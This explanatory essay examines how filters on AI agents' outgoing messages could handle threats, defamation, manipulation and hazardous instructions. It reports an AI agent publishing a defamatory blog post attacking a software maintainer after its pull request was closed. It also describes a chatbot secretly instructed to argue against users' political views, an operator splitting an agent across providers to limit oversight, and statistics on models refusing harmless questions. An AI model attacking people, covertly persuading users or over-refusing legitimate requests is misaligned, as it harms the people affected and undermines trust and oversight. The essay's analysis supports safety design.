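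Several of the important facts here are metadata. A shield that forbids an agent to contact anyone who has blocked it would have stopped Counterman's messages after the first block, without reading any of them. The rule targets harassment rather than threats, and it would not stop a threat in a first message, but in cases like this one it is easy to enforce and needs no classifier.

### What the words convey and what the speaker knows

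At Counterman's trial, the Colorado court applied an objective standard and found that a reasonable person would consider the messages threatening. The Supreme Court set the conviction aside. According to the summary from U.S. Courts, the state must also prove that the defendant had some understanding of how threatening the statements were. Proving recklessness is enough, meaning that the speaker consciously ignored a substantial risk that others would view the words as threatening violence.

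In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient. The speaker's awareness is a separate issue. It matters because if the state could punish people for honestly misjudging how their words would come across, many would keep quiet even when they had something lawful to say. To prevent that, the Court accepted that some people who frighten others will escape conviction.

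A shield only has to deal with what the words convey. It withholds a message and punishes nobody, so its designer does not have to settle whether a language model can be aware of a risk. Copying the standard for criminal liability would even be a mistake, because the shield would then pass a frightening message whenever its author had not realised how it sounded. Leaving out the mental state makes the task easier, but what remains is still the part for which the courts needed the laughter, the earlier murders and the history between the people involved. (The recipient plays a different role in defamation, where the harm comes from other people believing the text.)

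### One sentence from two senders

Suppose two people use the same email agent. One organizes a school carpool, and a parent has just asked whether the driver needs directions. The other lost a job last week and is writing to the manager who made the decision. For both, the agent proposes the same 42-character message, "I know where your daughter goes to school." Each email goes to one reader outside the sender's household at eight in the evening.

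A designer could separate them by adding two fields to the alphabet, one for the relationship between sender and recipient (carpool, former employee, other) and one for whether there has been an earlier dispute (yes or no). This makes the alphabet six times as large. The table applies the new fields to four emails.

| Sender | Relationship | Earlier dispute | Body | Threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
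| Carpool organizer | carpool | no | I know where your daughter goes to school. | no |
| Dismissed employee | former employee | yes | I know where your daughter goes to school. | very likely |
| Dismissed employee | former employee | yes | I know where to return the laptop. | no |
| Dismissed employee who also drives in the carpool | carpool or former employee | yes | I know where your daughter goes to school. | depends on what came before |

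The first two emails now have different letters, so the shield can permit one and forbid the other. But the second and third share a letter, so a shield that blocks the threat also prevents the employee from arranging to return the laptop. The new fields describe only the situation, so the shield also has to read the message.

Filling in the fields also takes judgment. A personnel database can show who has lost a job, and a membership list can show who belongs to the carpool. But the employee in the fourth row has lost a job and also belongs to the carpool, so somebody has to decide which relationship the email belongs to. The sentence is probably an answer if the manager asked about directions an hour earlier, but it may not be if the manager asked last month, before the dismissal.

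The field for disputes is even harder to fill in. A complaint about a parking space, or a dismissal that both sides called amicable, may or may not count as a dispute. A person or a model has to read the earlier correspondence and decide whether it shows one, which is the same kind of judgment as before, applied to older messages. If two carpool parents fell out over petrol money in a car park, there may be no correspondence to read, and the field will be marked "no" despite the dispute.

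### Word lists and veiled threats

A list of threatening words would avoid these judgments, but it would supply only part of what experts use to assess threats. *The Grievance Dictionary* (2020) presents such a list for threat assessment, the professional work of judging how dangerous a person is. Experts proposed categories, volunteers supplied words for each, a program added related words, and other volunteers rated how well each word fitted. The experts rated their experience with judging threats from language at 8.17 out of 10 on average, and their answers showed that threat assessments depend on a wide variety of factors.

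Makers of such lists can reduce false alarms by including only the most explicit phrases. *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media* (2020) describes a list of 286 Arabic phrases in which "I" or "we" threatens "you" with physical harm, for example "I burn you". Its compilers searched Twitter by hand and found that phrases with a third-person subject were almost never threats, so they excluded them. They also dropped milder phrases such as "I push you", partly because people are more likely to use them figuratively.

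These are sensible choices for catching open threats, but they exclude most veiled ones by design. An English list built in the same way would miss the posters, which threatened nobody in the first person, and the email to Kyle, which mentions no physical harm. The only verbs in the sentence about the daughter's school are "know" and "goes", so the list would miss that sentence too. The designer could add it to the list, but the shield would then also block the carpool organizer.

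Measurements of how much indirect wording hurts detection are easier to find for hate speech than for threats. *ImpScore* (2024) introduces a program that rates how indirectly a sentence expresses its meaning, from 0 to 2. Its developers sorted hateful sentences into eight bands by score and gave them to GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's moderation tool. On two of the three test sets, all three systems became steadily less accurate as the sentences became more indirect, and they detected very little in the highest bands.

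These three systems are now old, though as trained models they had an advantage over word lists. Newer models are probably better at recognising hints, but they would also lack the sentence's history if they received only the sentence, as these systems did.

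## Defamation: an agent's blog post about a software maintainer

Someone who knows the people involved can usually recognise a threat. Defamation, a false statement that damages a person's reputation, is harder to recognise because even a reader who knows everyone involved may not know whether the statement is true. In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking the reputation of a volunteer programmer, Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh documented the attack in unusual detail. He calls the post defamatory, though that is his judgment and not a court's.

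### A closed pull request

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Outsiders propose changes to it through pull requests on GitHub, and a maintainer accepts or closes each one. The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act through online accounts with little supervision.

*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's own account of the dispute, describes replacing a slow function with a faster one in three places, which cut a test's running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was for human contributors. The agent then searched his GitHub record and found at least seven accepted performance improvements. It wrote a post of about 1,100 words, published it on its blog and linked to it under the closed request. All this took about two hours.

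According to the agent's own summary, the post accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy because matplotlib had accepted a 25% speedup from him but refused a 36% speedup from the agent. It attributed the refusal to "ego and insecurity". The comment linking to the post, which Willison reproduces, addressed Shambaugh by username and ended "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

In his series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives other reasons for the refusal. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, to limit the burden on its volunteer reviewers. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to make the change. The maintainers later decided that the speedup varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

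The agent soon published an apology, also dated 11 February, but the original attack stayed online. In the copy kept in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, the agent calls its response "personal and unfair" and accepts that maintainers have good reasons for setting limits.

The post also convinced some readers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. This is an informal count by the post's target, but it suggests that the post reached people who knew only the agent's version.

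### What the operator said

The agent's operator left it running for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

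The agent's instructions were to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog often about the work. When the agent reported that someone had commented on a request, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before publication, and says that their only response to the later complaints was to tell the agent to act more professionally. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but the surrounding denials suggest that "not" is missing.

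A text file called SOUL.md described the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be "an asshole". On most readings, the second instruction would have ruled out the post, but no separate program checked the agent's posts against it.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. His evidence includes GitHub records of activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours into that stretch. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but noted that an operator could also easily prompt it to. Whose idea it was makes little difference for a shield, which would check the post before publication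 in any case.

### Invented quotations

On 13 February the technology magazine Ars Technica published an article about the case that attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one, in which he supposedly warned that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, said he had been ill and had mistaken a ChatGPT paraphrase for the original wording.

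Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief of Ars Technica, called the fabrication "a serious failure of our standards" in the magazine's *Editor’s Note* (2026). The magazine withdrew the article and later dismissed Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

The invented sentence is grammatical, polite and close to what Shambaugh believes, so it probably did him little harm. But a program could not tell from the wording alone that he did not write it. It would have to compare the sentence with his blog, which he had set up to block AI agents. He suspects that this block is why the tool made up quotations.

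According to the blogger thinkingaides in *Controller Error*, The Guardian seems to have later misidentified him as the person in charge of the agent, although the research report behind the article correctly identified him as the maintainer.

### The elements of defamation

In the United States, a defamation plaintiff generally has to prove five things about a damaging statement. The table shows where a shield could find each one.

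| Element | Where to find it | The post about Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|
| It states a fact | text, read in its setting | mixes facts with opinions |
| It is false | the world | Shambaugh disputes some of the claims |
| It is about an identifiable person | text, sometimes the world | gives his name and username |
| Someone else receives it | metadata | appeared on a public blog |
| The speaker was at fault | the world | the operator says nobody reviewed it |

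Only the fourth element can be determined from metadata. The third is often easy to read from the text, but a text can identify a person without naming them. For example, "the maintainer who closed pull request 31132" identifies Shambaugh to anyone who looks up the number.

Fault concerns what the speaker knew or should have checked. A private plaintiff usually has to show at least negligence. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, a rule the Supreme Court later extended to public figures. These tests fit people better than language models. *New sources of inaccuracy* points out that AI systems can produce false statements without anyone intending to deceive, so a court has to look for fault in the conduct of a developer or an operator. A shield can ignore fault, just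 as it can ignore the speaker's state of mind in a threat.

A shield against defamation must take falsity into account. If it blocked every damaging statement about an identifiable person, it would also block a patient's justified complaint about a surgeon and a warning that a named contractor takes deposits and disappears.

A narrower rule would have worked in Shambaugh's case. A shield could forbid the agent to publish any text containing the username of someone who has closed one of its requests. This would have stopped both the post and the comment with a simple text search. It would also have stopped the agent from addressing an apology to him, and the agent could have got around it by describing him instead. The rule may still be worth having for an agent whose job is to fix bugs, but it would not catch a false statement about someone who had never closed one of the agent's requests.

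### When a true sentence becomes false

Suppose a hospital's agent proposes to email a clinic the sentence "Dr. Lee's medical licence is suspended." On Monday this is true, and the clinic needs to know. On Tuesday at noon the medical board restores the licence. If the agent sends the same sentence to the same clinic that afternoon, it is false, and Dr. Lee could lose a job because of it.

Metadata records when the sentence was sent, but neither that time nor the text shows when the board acted. A lookup table of harmful texts would need a new entry for this sentence at noon on Tuesday, and somebody would have to notice that the entry was needed.

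As with the pharmacy's prescriptions, the designer can supply the missing fact, in this case by connecting the shield to the board's register. The labels can then be accurate as long as the register is up to date and the program correctly identifies which Dr. Lee the email means. The same approach would work for unpaid invoices or court judgments.

No register covers the claim "Dr. Lee was drunk at work on Friday." Two nurses may disagree about it, but a shield still has to pass or block the email. Courts handle the same problem by assigning the burden of proof. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the US Supreme Court required a private person who sues a newspaper over a matter of public concern to prove that the statement is false. In England, the person who made the statement has to prove that it is true. A shield built on the American rule would pass the email and one built on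 the English rule would block it, but each would sometimes be wrong.

### Opinion and innuendo

A claim about a licence can be false in a way that an opinion cannot, but an accusation is not an opinion just because it begins with "I think". In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court considered a sports column suggesting that a wrestling coach had lied under oath. The Court refused to create a separate exemption for anything labelled opinion. It asked whether a reasonable reader could take the column to state or imply a fact that can be proved false. It found that a reader could take it to say the coach lied, which a court can check by comparing his testimony with other evidence.

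The post about Shambaugh contains both opinion and factual claims. "Gatekeeping" is a value judgment, and a court might well treat "insecurity" as a guess about motives that readers can weigh for themselves. The size of the two speedups is a matter of fact, and so, at least in part, is the reason the agent's request was closed. In the passage quoted by 404 Media, the agent wrote that this happened because Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", which presents a project rule as one man's decision. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) records only that Shambaugh disputed claims in the post, not whether they were true.

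The comparison of speedups can mislead even if both figures, 25% and 36%, are correct. It suggests that only prejudice can explain why matplotlib accepted the smaller improvement. A reader who also knew that the task was reserved for beginners would probably not draw that conclusion.

Lawyers call a damaging suggestion of this kind innuendo, and it can be defamatory even if every sentence is true. In *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978), a newspaper reported that a woman went to the Nichols home, found her husband there with Mrs. Nichols, and shot her. The newspaper left out that Mr. Nichols and two neighbours were also in the house, so readers could easily infer an affair. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that the truth of the individual statements was no defence if the article as a whole gave a false impression.

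A fact-checking program that tested the newspaper's sentences one at a time would have passed all of them. To catch the problem, it would need information about who else was in the house and a way to work out what readers would infer without that information.

### One reader can be enough

Defamation requires a reader other than the target, whereas a threat works when its target learns of it. A false accusation sent only to the person it accuses is therefore not defamation. Suppose an agent in a dispute with an accountant called Priya can write either to her or to her manager.

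| Message | Sent only to Priya | Sent only to her manager |
|---|---|---|
| "Drop the complaint or you will get hurt." | the threat reaches its target | Priya may never learn of it |
| "Priya stole from the client account." (false) | no other reader, so no defamation | defamation with a single reader |

A designer might want to give each recipient one risk score, so that the shield can be stricter with riskier ones. Priya should have the higher score for threats, but her manager should have the higher score for defamation. If the designer gives each of them the higher of their two scores, both are rated high-risk and the scores no longer distinguish between them. Separate scores for threats and accusations would solve this, but the shield would then have to classify each message before it could look up the score.

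A message can also do harm when only one person reads it. Priya's manager could dismiss her over the email even if nobody else saw it. A rule that a person must approve public posts would have let the operator see the attack on Shambaugh before it was published, but it would not cover a private email to an employer.

The agent in Shambaugh's case reached both kinds of reader. Anyone could read the blog, and the comment under the request ensured that Shambaugh would see the post too. In a passage that Willison quotes, Shambaugh described the episode as an attempt by an AI to "bully its way into your software". The post could put pressure on him because other people could read it.

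### AI-generated statements in court

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) was one of the first American rulings on a false statement by a language model. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by a gun-rights group. In ChatGPT's summary, the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl doubted the summary, found within about an hour and a half that it was false, and never published it.

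A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and Riehl's own doubts. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone met the stricter standard of fault that applied to him as a public figure. Finally, it relied on his admission that he had suffered no actual loss.

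So whether a false sentence counts as a statement of fact depends on where it appears and who reads it. Riehl was a sceptical reader who had seen several warnings and had access to the real lawsuit. People who followed a link to MJ Rathbun's blog were in a different position, so *Walters* is a weak guide to a case like Shambaugh's.

Other American lawsuits ended before any court decided whether the output was defamatory. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, the company's search engine had produced a summary that merged true statements about Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with true statements about Jeffrey Battle, who had gone to prison for conspiring to wage war against the United States. A federal court sent the dispute to private arbitration in 2024. Meta settled in August 2025 with Robby Starbuck, an activist who had sued because its chatbot linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

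A German case is closer to that of an agent posting in public. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI, in a preliminary ruling, to stop its chatbot Grok from spreading a false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. Grok had made the claim on the social network X, and the court treated Grok's posts as the company's own statements. Campact knew whom to sue because xAI runs the account under its own product's name. But Shambaugh would first have to identify an anonymous operator, who had split the agent's work among models from several companies.

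## Manipulation: harm that depends on the reader

Manipulation affects the reader of a message, whereas defamation harms the person described. A manipulative message leads its reader to a belief or decision they would not have reached with a fair view of the matter. The message can be polite and every sentence in it true. Advertisers, doctors and friends also try to change people's minds, often for good reasons, so a shield against manipulation has to distinguish bad influence from good.

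Manipulators often hide what they are doing, and an unusually persuasive message seems more suspicious. Experiments from 2026 suggest that neither of these warning signs reliably predicts the other.

### A chatbot with a private goal

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

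For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with an extra paragraph in its instructions, headed "Private confidential goals". Under these instructions, the model was to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone) in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally, such as in a question about jobs or taxes. Everyone else used the unmodified chatbot. At the end, the researchers invited 632 of these people to a survey, and about four in five took part. The survey included one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

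The researchers then treated answers about a payment of $1,500 a month as votes. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote about 1 percentage point towards the chatbot's side (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect may be zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale of three questions, the covert argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

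The covert group received much less of the argument than the open group, so this does not show that hiding an argument makes it weak. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject. Where the chatbot did raise it, the relevant sentences totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group's. The open group also answered the questions immediately after its conversation, while many in the covert group had last read an argument days or weeks earlier.

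In an earlier pilot on the same platform, researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to defend it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect in the main experiment. Open influence also varies. Velez and colleagues compare their covert effect to that of campaign advertisements, which try to persuade people openly.

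So a labelling function cannot use hidden influence as a substitute for large effects, or the reverse. If it blocks hidden influence to prevent large effects, it stops the passing remark about basic income but permits the conversation that moved 21 votes in 100. A function that blocks whatever persuades well stops open argument, which people may want to hear.

Hidden influence is also hard to recognise in a single message. The unmodified chatbot argued the same side by chance with slightly under 1% of its users, compared with 44% in the covert group. A sentence such as "A basic income would help people through a change of job" could come from either version. A shield could read the chatbot's instructions, but whoever wrote the hidden paragraph may also control the shield. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could send a chatbot the same prompts repeatedly and watch for answers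 that become more political. This might well work, but it requires comparing many answers, whereas a shield has to decide about each one before it is sent.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

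Compared with the control group, randomly chosen laypeople shifted the ratings by 4.7 points, and the top performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid preparation. AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21.

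The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A content-blind shield could enforce such limits. But the limited AI still shifted opinions by roughly 10 points, and the limits would weaken an honest explanation of a vaccine as much as a dishonest one.

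A shield's designer also can't count on readers to notice false claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the reader's impression that the other side had lied or made things up.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But someone who has already donated or voted cannot undo the donation or vote when the effect wears off.

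### Four accounts of manipulation

If neither secrecy nor success defines manipulation, a designer might look to philosophy for a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews several accounts and the objections to them. To compare four of these accounts, suppose a gym's agent writes to Marta, who wants to cancel her membership and has mentioned that she is lonely.

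| Manipulation is influence that... | A message it classifies well | A message it misses |
|---|---|---|
| bypasses reason | a video in which "Don't cancel" flashes by too fast to notice | "Your trainer will be so hurt if you leave." |
| is covert | a reply about opening hours that mentions in passing how many people regret leaving | "Please stay. I'll ask again every day until you agree." |
| applies pressure short of coercion | "Please stay. I'll ask again every day until you agree." | "Members who cancel can never rejoin." (false) |
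| exploits a weakness | "Who else would notice if you stopped coming?" | "Members who cancel can never rejoin." (false) |

Marta thinks about her trainer's feelings before she decides, so the guilt trip does not bypass her reasoning. She cannot miss the daily nagging, so it is not covert. The lie about rejoining puts no pressure on her and would fool people who have no particular weakness.

Joel Rudinow, who proposed the account based on weakness in 1978, saw the last problem and defined manipulation as using either deception or a supposed weakness. A shield's designer could go further and block any message that fits at least one account. Philosophers object that such a list does not explain what its items have in common, but a shield can apply the list without that explanation.

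It needs to avoid false alarms, but a longer list produces more of them. For instance, if "bypasses reason" covers every appeal to feeling, it includes graphic warnings about smoking, which few people consider manipulative.

The list also requires information that the email does not contain. "Who else would notice if you stopped coming?" is cruel to Marta but might be a joke to a member who trains with six cousins. Two ordinary readers can take the same words differently, which is a simpler difficulty than the undecidability result for idealized recipients who carry out any program exactly.

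Some accounts also depend on the sender's state of mind. Claudia Mills, for example, describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly presents bad reasons as good ones. On that view, the false claim about rejoining is manipulation if the agent knows the real policy and an honest mistake if it has an outdated one. A shield using this definition would have to account for what the agent knew, which a shield against threats can ignore. Other philosophers require only that the reasons be bad, a definition that would suit a shield better.

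### Misleading with true statements

A shield that checked every factual claim would catch the lie about rejoining, but not a misleading selection of facts. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die from it. These are equivalent, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the first. People disagree about whether a surgeon who chooses the first for that reason is manipulating the patient, since the surgeon has to present the number in some way.

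A true statement can mislead by leaving out a fact. Suppose a bank's agent writes to a retired teacher, "The fund rose in seven of the last ten years." This is true, but the fund gained 3% in each good year and lost 12% in each bad one. €10,000 invested at the start would have shrunk to about €8,380, because 1.03⁷ × 0.88³ ≈ 0.838. The message would not mislead an analyst with the fund's full record on screen, but the teacher might move her savings into the fund because of it.

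Velez and colleagues tested one-sided selection of this kind in a pilot. The model had hidden instructions to present the strongest evidence of social media's benefits, not to volunteer harms, and to steer web searches towards favourable studies. The instructions did not require any false claims about social media. A comparison group used a chatbot instructed to give both sides. People who used the one-sided version became less likely to believe that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health, and a smaller difference remained eight weeks later.

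The bank could require every message about past performance to include the total return. This rule would fix the email to the teacher, but only because somebody anticipated that omission.

### The ban in the EU's AI Act

Lawmakers have to define manipulation too. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission has published non-binding guidelines on the ban.

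The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* summarises the conditions for the ban. The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the aim or effect of substantially distorting someone's behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and a plausible causal link must connect the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The ban can apply even without intent to manipulate.

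In the teacher's case, a shield that also has the fund's returns can detect part of the technique from the email. It cannot determine the effect from the email, because that depends on whether she would have invested anyway. Velez and colleagues needed a comparison group of over a thousand people to estimate an effect, and even then they learned only the average, not whose minds had changed. The harm depends on how much she invests and what the fund does next. A shield could estimate how likely serious harm is if it had access to her accounts, but not from the email alone.

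Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover transparent and accurate appeals to emotion, or minor influences on behaviour. The covert chatbot would probably fall outside the ban even though it hid its aim, since it barely changed anyone's opinion and caused no obvious harm. EU consumer law offers the "average consumer" as a standard for judging whether behaviour was distorted, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that this may not help when an AI system tailors each message to one person.

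The European Commission's *Recital 29*, the official explanation of the ban, adds that harm may accumulate over time. A regulator can collect months of messages and ask the teacher what she understood, but a shield has to allow or block each message before she reads it.

### Whether two people would give the same label

More information would not settle every case. Suppose two people know everything about Marta, the gym and the agent. One considers "Your trainer will be so hurt if you leave" a fair reminder, because the trainer turned down another client for her, while the other considers it emotional blackmail. They disagree about what Marta owes her trainer. If the shield's designer asks such people to label examples for a classifier, the classifier has no consistent standard to learn.

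*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents a small language model that takes a written policy and a text, and labels whether the text breaks the policy. As a condition of the method, its developers wanted only policies that different people would apply the same way, with an F1 score of at least 0.9 between raters.

An F1 score of 0.9 is a stricter standard than 90% agreement. Suppose two raters each flag 100 of 1,000 messages as manipulative. If they flag 90 of the same messages, the F1 score is 0.9. If they flag only 50 of the same messages, the score drops to 0.5, but they still agree on 900 of the 1,000 messages, including 850 that neither flagged.

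To keep their policies clear, Chakrabarti and colleagues left out criteria that require a rater to judge whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Most accounts of manipulation need at least one of these. CoPE's seven subject areas do not include manipulation. Harassment, perhaps the closest to it, had the lowest score at 0.73, compared with 0.91 for hate speech. The developers do not know whether inconsistent data or the subject itself explains the difference.

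They also tested their policies less strictly than the threshold suggests. An AI tool labelled the same texts under two wordings of each policy, and people reviewed the mismatches. Comparing labels from two people with different ideas about guilt would be a harder test. Philosophers also disagree somewhat about how to use the word "manipulation", and Anne Barnhill has suggested that ordinary usage is inconsistent.

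### Deadlines, disclosures and banned subjects

A designer can avoid much of this disagreement by banning a few specific practices, such as false deadlines, instead of manipulation as a whole. If the gym's agent writes "This offer ends tonight", the shield can check the gym's database and block the email if the offer runs until Friday. Raters would rarely disagree about such a case. But "I can't hold this price much longer" also sets a deadline, and a person or program has to recognise it as one. The gym can also get around the ban by ending the offer at midnight and starting an identical one in the morning, which makes the deadline true.

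Disclosure is even easier to enforce, because a shield can add "An AI wrote this message" to every email without reading any of them. Readers may have a right to know this, but knowing it does not seem to protect them from persuasion. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which such labels made messages no less persuasive, although most participants believed the labels. The people in the covert experiment already knew that they were using a chatbot but did not know its goal.

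A rule about topics would have helped the users more. Velez and colleagues counted mentions of basic income by searching for fixed terms, and a shield could use the same search to stop a chatbot from raising the topic before the user does. If the designer had thought to list basic income, this rule would have blocked most of the covert arguments, along with some harmless remarks. It would not have stopped the one-sided answers about social media, because the users raised that topic themselves.

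## Hazardous instructions: harm spread over several messages

A search for fixed terms could keep a chatbot from raising basic income, because people rarely discuss it without naming it, but the same method works badly against hazardous instructions, which are texts that help a reader carry out a dangerous procedure. A safety course, a news report and a criminal's notes about a poison share most of their vocabulary. Sometimes they also share facts, since a malicious reader can learn which two chemicals to combine from a warning not to store them together.

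A procedure can also arrive in pieces over several weeks, and each piece may be harmless alone.

### Killing a process and killing a person

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests how much language models rely on wording. It contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, 25 for each of ten types, such as figures of speech, video games and historical events. It also contains 200 questions that a model should refuse, written by changing as few words as possible in the harmless ones. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program, is paired with "kill a person".

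Two annotators read each answer and decided whether the model had complied, refused fully or refused partly. The table gives the full refusals. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation.

| Model | Harmless questions refused | Dangerous questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
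| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as games, although it mostly recognised the context. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. They suspect words like "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous contexts during safety training, but could not check this because Meta had not published the training data.

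A few sentences about safety made Mistral refuse far more dangerous questions, but also twelve times as many harmless ones as before.

These pairs are still an easy test, because the two questions in a pair differ in their text. A guard that reads the text can separate them, and GPT-4 nearly managed this in 2023. Also, *XSTest* tests answers to users' questions, whereas a shield checks what an agent is about to send.

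### Over-refusal and missed harm in 2026

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, wrongly refused harmless prompts and how often they gave harmful answers to toxic ones. The two error rates had a correlation of −0.03, so a buyer can infer almost nothing about a model's harmful answers from how often it refuses harmless prompts. On a set of borderline questions, Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors, at 0.8% and 0.16%.

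So a model can make fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other. But most of these models are small and much less capable than the current leading ones, and the figures for missed harm depend on which model grades the answers. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, and their verdicts largely matched on refusals of harmless prompts but often differed on which answers were harmful.

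Among leading models, much of the over-blocking now comes from separate classifiers. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, very rarely refuses harmless prompts on topics such as its usage policy and users' wellbeing. The classifiers around the model are much stricter. At launch, Anthropic said its safeguards intervene in under 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* cites a result from the testing company Vals AI, in which the refusal rate was nearly 100% on questions about biology and cybersecurity. The two figures are compatible because most sessions concern neither subject. Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the long tasks in the test Agents' Last Exam.

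The classifiers can also be inconsistent. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes a week in which Anthropic's Claude Opus refused basic questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In September a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, asked six models about a laboratory method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. This was a single question, but it came from an expert with an ordinary professional reason to ask.

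### A procedure in ten parts

Even a classifier that judged each message perfectly in isolation could miss harm that builds up over several messages. Suppose a reader can carry out a dangerous procedure only after receiving all ten of its parts, and any nine are harmless. The alphabet has eleven letters, one for each part and one for everything else. The rule is that the agent must never send all ten parts to the same reader.

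A shield without memory has to treat each part of a ten-part procedure the same way every time. If it permits all ten parts, the reader eventually has the whole procedure. If it always blocks one part, it blocks that part even when the reader is missing another one and the message is therefore harmless. To be both sound and permissive, the shield has to keep a record of what the agent has sent.

A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 gives the exact size of that record. If some continuation would break the rule after one history of messages but not after another, the automaton must be in different states after the two histories, because from a single state it would treat the continuation the same way both times. If no continuation separates two histories in this way, they can share a state. The smallest automaton therefore has exactly one state for each group of histories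 that can share one.

Suppose the agent has sent the set of parts *A* in one history and a different set *B* in another. One set contains a part that the other lacks, for example part 4, which is in *A* but not in *B*. If the agent now sends every part except part 4, the reader has all ten parts after *A* but is still missing part 4 after *B*. The two histories therefore need different states. Order and repetition don't matter, so histories with the same set of parts can share a state. With *k* parts, this gives 2ᵏ states, one per subset, or 1,024 for ten parts.

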